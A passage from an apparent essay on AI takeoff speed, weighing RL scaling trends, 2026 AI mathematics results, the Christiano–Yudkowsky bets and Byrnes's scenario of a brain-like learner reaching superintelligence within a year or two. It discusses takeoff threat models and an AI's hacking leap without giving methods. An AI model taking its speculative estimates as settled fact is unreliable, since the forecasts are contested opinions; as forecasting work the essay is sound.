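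Newer work confirms the curves but shows that they are of limited use as forecasts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the ceiling usually appears only at a late stage that most training runs lack the compute to reach. Before that, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the S-shape, and both explain more than 99% of the variation on average. Extrapolations are reliable up to about twice the compute of the fitted data in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning. OpenAI increased compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, well outside that range.

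Toby Ord argued in 2025 that increasing RL compute also improves models rather little. From OpenAI's charts for o1, he estimated that a ten-thousandfold increase in RL training gave about the same improvement as a hundredfold increase in the compute used for each answer. If that is right, the rapid gains depended on RL starting from a tiny base, and they should fade as RL becomes expensive. The online post *METR Time Horizons* similarly predicts that the growth of time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable part of compute spending.

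METR's figures showed no such slowdown by November 2026, but by then OpenAI's pretraining had also sped up and AI was doing more of the research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) attributes part of the recent acceleration to RL having made progress easier, and part to AI labour, which Davidson thinks has already produced a speed-up of about twofold. The period from late 2024 to the end of 2025 is therefore the best test of RL alone. The index stayed close to its new trend line then, and time horizons grew faster but did not jump.

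### Hacking and mathematics

Some individual skills improved more abruptly than the averages. In April 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its ability to hack. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which Epoch AI published that June, puts the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but leaves unclear how much better it is in practice at finding them. The index showed a similar lead when reasoning models arrived. A lead of this size is negligible by AI Impacts' standard, but Anthropic thought it important enough to withhold the model from the public.

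The results in mathematics in the autumn of 2026 were more startling. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. One specialist said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). A smaller result came in November, when a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum conjecture from 2008 by its third day (Linford, 2026, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude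 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model turned the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours.

Only a year earlier, the headlines had been about school competitions. Still, it is hard to call the move to open problems a jump in the sense used here, because an open problem is either solved or unsolved, so there was no earlier trend to jump from. A steady rise in ability can produce this pattern, since equal gains in ability multiply the odds of success by the same factor in the formula behind the index. If the odds of solving a hard problem start at 1 to 10,000 and grow 50-fold each year, they reach 1 to 4 after two years and 12.5 to 1 after three.

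| Year | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 93% |

Someone who counted solved problems would see almost none for a year or more, and then many in a short time. The factor of 50 is invented, but the index partly supports this reading, since even Fable 5.2 was only about five months ahead of trend that autumn.

OpenAI also spent far more effort on one problem than developers used to. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the result is weaker evidence of what the agents could do unaided.

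None of this would have served as a warning. A mathematician following the index in the spring of 2026 could not have told from it that the next rise would come with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

The Riemann hypothesis was also proved with AI in November 2026, which Yudkowsky had proposed as a test. World output growth was nowhere near 7% a year. If the proof counts as automated, it is a real point in Yudkowsky's favour, though his warning that the problem might suit machine learning now looks apt, since so many other theorems were proved in the same months.

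### The Olympiad bet

The bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad had firmer terms. Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at 8%. The forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for a stricter version of the challenge was also about 8%, with a median date of 2039.

Christiano raised his figure after looking at ten past contests. He thought four were probably beyond even a very impressive theorem prover, four were tough but possible, and two were easier to imagine a machine winning. He had forgotten how often solving four of the six problems is enough for gold. But his median guess was that automated solvers would manage only 10% of a broad class of Olympiad problems within five years, which proved much too low. Yudkowsky reasoned from a possible breakthrough rather than a trend. He suspected that the field was missing a trick comparable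 to AlphaGo's combination of search and neural networks, and said he would not be surprised by shocking headlines one year and a gold medal the next.

AI went through an intermediate step before winning gold. In July 2024, a year before the two winning systems solved five of the six problems, a DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard, one point short of gold. Christiano had predicted that if an AI won gold, there was only about a 20% chance it would solve all six problems. He guessed that Yudkowsky might expect AI to go straight past the human level and put the chance at 50% or more.

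AI's failure to solve the sixth problem favours Christiano by 0.8 to 0.5, or 1.6 to 1, if Christiano's guess about Yudkowsky was fair. That nearly cancels the gold medal's 2 to 1 in favour of Yudkowsky. The gold came earlier than a gradualist extrapolating from 2021 expected, but AI had reached silver level first and did not get a perfect score. This fits the broad measures, where the change of pace was much more noticeable than any single step.

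Christiano had also calculated that a bet of this kind could settle little. If he gave each of eight events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave each 12%, the odds in favour of Christiano's view would double if none happened, and would shift towards Yudkowsky's by a factor of about one and a half if one did. The two never put together a list of eight such questions.

### A smooth shift, or no shift at all

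A gradualist can read these results as a paradigm shift that barely moved the broad measures. The training signal changed from prediction to reward, but the index jumped by less than a year's worth of progress. Rivals also caught up quickly. DeepSeek's R1 appeared four months after o1-preview and scored 139.7, compared with 135.8 for o1-preview.

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed what would seriously challenge the gradualist view before powerful AI was obviously close. Christiano said that big applications of AI would do so if they came from a clever insight in a field where few people were working. He accepted that a method could rise to prominence suddenly, because methods scale differently, but he expected heavy speculative investment beforehand. Reasoning models came from one of the best-funded laboratories in the busiest part of AI, so they do not fit his description of a challenge.

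The increase in the pace of progress is awkward for gradualists. A forecaster who expected progress to stay smooth in September 2024, and so extended the existing trend, would have underestimated progress by November 2026 by about four years' worth at the old pace. Gradualists do expect progress to speed up, but mainly because AI takes over more of the research. Here the pace more than doubled before AI could do much research.

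The other reading is that no true shift took place. Developers applied RL to a pretrained transformer, and nearly everything about the result depended on the pretraining. The model could learn from rewards only because pretraining had made it right some of the time. Better pretrained models also needed much less RL. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which a larger model matched a smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. Christiano had predicted in 2021 that powerful systems would learn mostly by imitating people, followed by much smaller amounts of feedback on longer tasks. R1-Zero's 3.75% fits that prediction rather well, and he regarded such a development as a continuation of the existing path.

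The risk with this reading is that people adopt it only after the trend has held, since anyone can then say that a smooth change of method was not a real one. That criticism applies less to Yudkowsky than to most, because the system he singled out in 2021 was MuZero, which learned its games without any human text. But he did not say in advance that adding RL to a language model would go smoothly, and Greenblatt had taken seriously the possibility that it would not.

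The second reading describes the mechanics better, so the smooth transition to RL is weak evidence about a learner that does without pretraining. Suppose someone who holds the pretraining-specific view would have given RL on a pretrained model about a 0.8 chance of preserving the trend. Then, as in the earlier example, the probability of "smooth everywhere" rises only from 52% to 59%. The change in the rate of progress may be a more useful precedent. RL at first took a few per cent of the training compute, and the yearly gain on the index more than doubled after it was added. A replacement for pretraining could change the pace by more than that, even if its first version were only slightly better than the last language model.

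## Whether a new kind of AI would start weak or strong

Steven Byrnes, who refused in 2023 to count language models as an early form of AGI, makes the most detailed case that their replacement would start strong. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects a small group to build superintelligence in a world that otherwise looks much like today's. Superintelligence here means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. The system would learn roughly as the brain does, and he thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, however smoothly they improve.

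### A learning algorithm in the cortex

Byrnes regards the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as a single learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The algorithm starts out more or less random and learns everything from vision to physics. It has to be fairly compact, because humans have only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body. Evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans, yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with this one design. So a compact algorithm that can do science exists, and nobody knows how it works. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about the layers of the cortex, and the simulations based on them are only toy models.

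His next premise is that language models lack this algorithm and get most of their power from imitating human text. In an interview in early 2026, he illustrated this by comparing language models with people. Millions of people, over thousands of years and with no outside teacher, invented science, technology and a world economy. He then imagined sealing millions of language models in a box for as long, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data, and doubted that they would keep building new knowledge on top of old. In the 2025 essay, he states this premise as a belief without arguing for it.

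The remaining premise is that most of the effort in building a brain-like learner would go into making it useful at all. Imitation makes a language model useful early, but Byrnes thinks imitation stops helping near the limits of what people already know. A brain-like learner would start from nothing, as AlphaZero did, and would have to work out for itself what a language model copies. Once it reached human understanding, it should need only a little more work to go further. Its developers could also speed it up, enlarge it, and run many copies that share what they learn.

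Byrnes attaches numbers to this picture, much more tentatively than he states the premises.

| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Compute to train a human-level system | 1,000 times less than language models used in 2022 |
| Work from the first impressive result to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time for the same step | 0 to 2 years |
| One training run, from a random start to adult level | A couple of weeks |
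| Time until somebody finds the new paradigm | Probably 5 to 25 years |

The numbers do not follow from the premises. The compute figure rests on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he defends elsewhere, and he introduces the figure for person-years with "I dunno". For comparison, he cites the language-model scenario AI 2027, which assumes millions of person-years for the same step. Someone could accept every premise and still think the step takes 3,000 person-years, or three years of work for a laboratory of 1,000 researchers. The same laboratory could do 30 person-years of work in eleven days if its staff could divide it perfectly.

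Some readers reject the premises too. One, replying to the essay, cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine-learning models have already captured much of how the cortex works. The same reader notes that several rivals to the transformer, including Mamba and the redesigned LSTM, match it without clearly beating it, which suggests that they all hit the same limit and that most gains come from scale. Another reader answers that the limit could come from the general approach all these networks share, as Byrnes would expect.

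### Why nobody has found it yet

The investment argument is that somebody should already have found an algorithm this valuable. Byrnes concedes that in fields with extreme profits at stake, sudden breakthroughs rarely bring huge new abilities that people could have had many years earlier. His exceptions are wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The suitcase and the bat are weak precedents because their fields attracted far less research money than AI does. The chain reaction had to wait for advances in physics, and Byrnes argues that gaps in our knowledge of the brain could be holding back the next paradigm in the same way.

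His other example was the Riemann hypothesis, which remained unproved despite a million-dollar prize and the prospect of lasting fame. Byrnes thought that even billions of dollars might not have produced a proof, and that one could still seem elegant in hindsight. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, as Yates (2026) recounts in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Two organisations that work on the proof-checking language Lean endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

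The proof doesn't refute Byrnes's main point, because the problem stayed open for 167 years while many able people wanted to solve it. It counts a little against his hope for elegance. The proof is about 17 million lines of code long, and Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. A short proof may still exist. The timing fits Byrnes's view better, since earlier in the year Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* had reported that neither people nor AI had made any progress on the hypothesis itself.

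### Poor versions before good ones

In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Ryan Greenblatt, who had tracked the growth of time horizons through 2025, accepts that a much more powerful paradigm may exist. But Greenblatt expects people to build a weak version first, and perhaps to combine it with language models so that it joins the existing trends. Even a paradigm with a simple core could take a long time to develop. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, which still took many years of research.

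Greenblatt also expects the new method to need an enormous amount of compute when it first works. As an illustration, an early version might need 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. The table compares this with Byrnes's figure, using a rough estimate of lifetime compute from the same discussion.

| Training run | Operations | Compared with GPT-4 | Cost at a 2025 price |
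|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's human-level system | 2 × 10^22 | 1/1,000 | $13,000 |
| One human lifetime | 3 × 10^23 | About 1/70 | $200,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 | $13 million |
| Greenblatt's early version | 3 × 10^26 | 15 times | $200 million |

Tens of thousands of groups could afford a training run costing $13,000, but only a large company or a government is likely to pay for one costing $200 million, and it would probably want evidence from smaller runs first. Byrnes accepts that early versions will be inefficient, but he expects researchers to fix the worst inefficiencies while the method still looks irrelevant, since nobody would choose a year-long training run over spending a few months speeding up the algorithm. Greenblatt expects someone with a huge cluster to run the wasteful version as soon as it can do valuable work. The outcome depends on whether anyone with a cluster believes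 in the method at that point.

Greenblatt also argues from how much compute it takes to cross the range of human skill. Based on AlphaZero and similar programs, Greenblatt estimates that ten times more compute improved a Go program by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill. At that rate, going from 2 standard deviations above average (better than about 98% of players) to 7.5 (strongly superhuman) would take about 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI in general, Greenblatt expects ten times more compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of the best humans, so the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more compute.

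These multiples would slow progress only if the first version already used most of the compute available. If compute kept growing fourfold a year, as it did in the decade to 2023, a 300-fold increase would take about four years and a 40,000-fold increase more than seven. But a laboratory starting from Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10^22 operations could multiply its compute by 300 and still use less than GPT-4 did. So the width of the human range matters much less if Byrnes is right about compute.

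Greenblatt adds that developers could smooth the transition by having a brain-like system learn by imitation far more than people do. Byrnes thinks that would make the system worse. When a language model is trained on text that uses a phrase in some situation, it becomes more likely to use the phrase in that situation. A person who hears a baffling remark asks what it means, and Byrnes thinks a reflex to repeat it would get in the way of understanding. Greenblatt replies that people learn a great deal from one another, whatever we call the process, and that developers need only find some use for human data. Existing systems are evidence for Greenblatt's view, since the first AlphaGo learned from human games before it improved through self-play, and reasoning models learn from rewards after learning to imitate text, although neither is the kind of learner Byrnes has in mind.

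Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that this comparison implies language models would already do a substantial share of human work before a new method, using vast compute over a year or two, overtook the best people. This scenario is quite different from a superintelligence built in a basement.

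Other readers argued that because natural selection improves things one small change at a time, each part of the brain's algorithm should have been useful when it appeared. If the algorithm combines 20 ideas, researchers who have found half of them should have something that works moderately well, and finding the rest could take a long time. An objector replied that engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but somebody who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Similarly, people who reverse-engineer the brain may not follow the path evolution took, and could reach the critical part last.

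Even gradual improvement could look abrupt to users. One commenter expects memory and continual learning (the ability to keep learning on the job) to work badly at first and improve step by step, but expects usefulness to change suddenly. As long as an AI makes occasional costly mistakes, someone has to check its work, so a task cannot cost less than the checking does. Once the AI is reliable enough to go unchecked, that cost disappears almost at once. An AI whose error rate fell steadily from 10% to 0.1% might transform a business only near the end of that decline.

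In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) maintains that even language models did not go through a long series of efficiency improvements. A new paradigm that needed such a series would take off slowly. He relies on Gundlach and colleagues, who traced most of the gain from better algorithms to the transformer. He guesses that, apart from the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data, better learning algorithms have cut training compute less than tenfold since 2018. Much of the remaining improvement came from better data, which he thinks a brain-like learner would not need.

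Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 over seven years came from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), learning algorithms (5), engineering for particular machines (2.5) and better data (8). Without hardware and data, the fall is about 12-fold. If the first brain-like system were 12 times less efficient than a mature one, a $13,000 run would cost $160,000, which wouldn't delay anyone for long. But we can't infer from this history whether the first version will be 12 times less efficient or 1,000 times, as in Greenblatt's illustration. Byrnes calls the comparison weak evidence and says he wrote the essay quickly and is not an expert on the subject.

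Greenblatt considers Byrnes's scenario unlikely but still takes the possibility of a sudden jump seriously. In another comment on the 2025 essay, Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within two weeks, before any better-funded group had built powerful AI. Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance of a paradigm shift or sudden algorithmic advance worth at least two years of overall AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance of one before extreme superintelligence.

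### Starting where language models stop

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expects the changeover to be much less dramatic. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) is mainly a response to people who think that AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted *t* years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance that it ends within *x* more years is *x*/(*t* + *x*). The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so an equally important discovery has a 50% chance of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance within three. A discovery as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, has a 50% chance of arriving within about sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five.

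These estimates are very rough because they use only each discovery's age as evidence, but they broadly agree with Byrnes's 5 to 25 years. Alexander and Byrnes disagree about what happens next. Alexander says that in the past, new paradigms let scaling continue when an old method could no longer turn extra compute into better results. If language models stall, he expects laboratories to spend a few months in confusion, trying existing proposals until one works. Progress will then most likely resume from where language models stopped and continue at the same rate.

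There is good reason to expect the level of AI capability to be continuous when laboratories switch to a new paradigm. A laboratory has little reason to adopt a new method until it outperforms the laboratory's current models, and then has strong reason to switch soon. If laboratories test alternatives often enough, they should notice a better method while its lead is still small.

The claim about the rate of progress is weaker, because a new method that starts out behind language models can only catch up by improving faster than they do, at least for a while. Progress already sped up without a large jump when developers added reinforcement learning to language models, and a new learning algorithm would be a bigger change.

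Alexander also thinks the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms as long as language models keep improving with scale. This helps Byrnes's case, because the laboratories may then not test the alternatives often enough to notice the crossing early.

The compute that laboratories already own could make the transition to a new paradigm abrupt. Alexander notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up, which they have now done. Any leading laboratory willing to bet on a new method could quickly train it with enough compute for a model the size of a human brain. This shortens the delay before a new paradigm matters, but it removes the slow growth in budgets that made the transformer's advantage appear gradually.

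Some practical obstacles remain. One reader asked whether today's graphics chips would suit a very different algorithm. Another pointed out that a human brain has around 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, or the memory of about 1,250 H100 chips, whereas Byrnes expects a single gaming graphics card to be enough. The objection fails if the brain's algorithm needs far fewer stored numbers than the brain has connections, but nobody can yet show that it does. Optimizing the software would also take time. Byrnes guesses that tuning a crude first implementation to particular hardware might make it 20 times more efficient, and that a threefold gain could remain even after many months of work. That implies the method could become about seven times more efficient in those months without any new idea, enough to make its early progress look steep.

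### What the alternatives can do so far

Research outside language models has produced some of the weak early versions that Greenblatt expects, at costs closer to those Byrnes expects. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its own answer. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids, it scored about 45% on the first version and 8% on the harder second version. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37% and 5%. But the network could only solve the kind of puzzle it had trained on, and in December OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 50% on the second version.

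An earlier model of the same type shows why claims about brain-inspired design need testing. The start-up Sapient Intelligence based its Hierarchical Reasoning Model on the way the brain processes information at different speeds. In August 2025, the organisation behind the puzzles examined the model and found that its brain-inspired structure added little compared with an ordinary transformer of similar size. Most of the benefit came from revising the answer repeatedly.

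Other researchers are building world models, which learn to predict what will happen in an environment so that an agent can plan. Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported in *Nature* in April 2025 that their agent Dreamer learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, with no human examples. Dreamer practised inside its own learned model of the game. This way of learning is closer to Byrnes's idea of how people learn than language-model pretraining is. In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot data, it could guide robot arms to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new surroundings, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time.

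Yann LeCun, who had championed this approach at Meta, left to found a world-model company that raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Investors were therefore willing to fund an alternative before it could compete with language models, which is some evidence that a new paradigm would not go unnoticed. This is less reassuring about small projects like Samsung's, which don't need such funding and are closer to the work that worries Byrnes, in which researchers try out toy models and publish the results openly.

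None of these systems comes close to doing a person's job. This is little evidence against Byrnes's view, because he expects the decisive algorithm to look like a niche interest until very shortly before it becomes superintelligent, even if it has found some profitable use in robotics. Stronger evidence against it would be an alternative that overtook language models across many kinds of work and then took years to surpass the best people, which is unlikely on his estimates.

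### Whether language models would find it first

By late 2026 language models had become serious research tools, so they might help find the paradigm that replaces them. Byrnes predicted in 2025 that they would help only in the way search engines and programming libraries do. The Riemann proof suggests that Byrnes underestimated them. Alpöge chose the direction of the search but, according to MoveTheNeedle.news, credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which is help a search engine doesn't provide.

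Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but small experiments may not show how good a learning algorithm is. AI agents running thousands of them could discard a training method whose benefit, like the transformer's, appears mainly at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* counts the influence of such methods as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to how large future progress will be. If Byrnes is right that the next algorithm needs very little compute, agents are more likely to find it.

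One reply to Byrnes argued that language models would have to surpass human researchers before they could invent a better paradigm. In that case the world would have had some warning, and the takeoff might count as slow on Christiano's test. But the new system could still improve very quickly, because the agents that discovered it could also tune and scale it. Byrnes says he is not sure he cares who makes the discovery, since he mainly worries about what follows.

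His later statements show only modest changes. In the interview he said he probably would not have predicted how capable language models had become. He also dropped the word "plateau", because the models could keep improving in some ways without ever matching the brain in others. He still expected the next paradigm to go from almost unknown to radical superintelligence in a year or two, or less. In a discussion in the summer of 2026 he repeated that language models would never be able to figure things out over long periods as people do, but admitted that he found it hard to use this limit to predict what they will fail to do. Until he can, even a result as striking as the Riemann proof can do little to confirm or refute the premise his scenario depends on.
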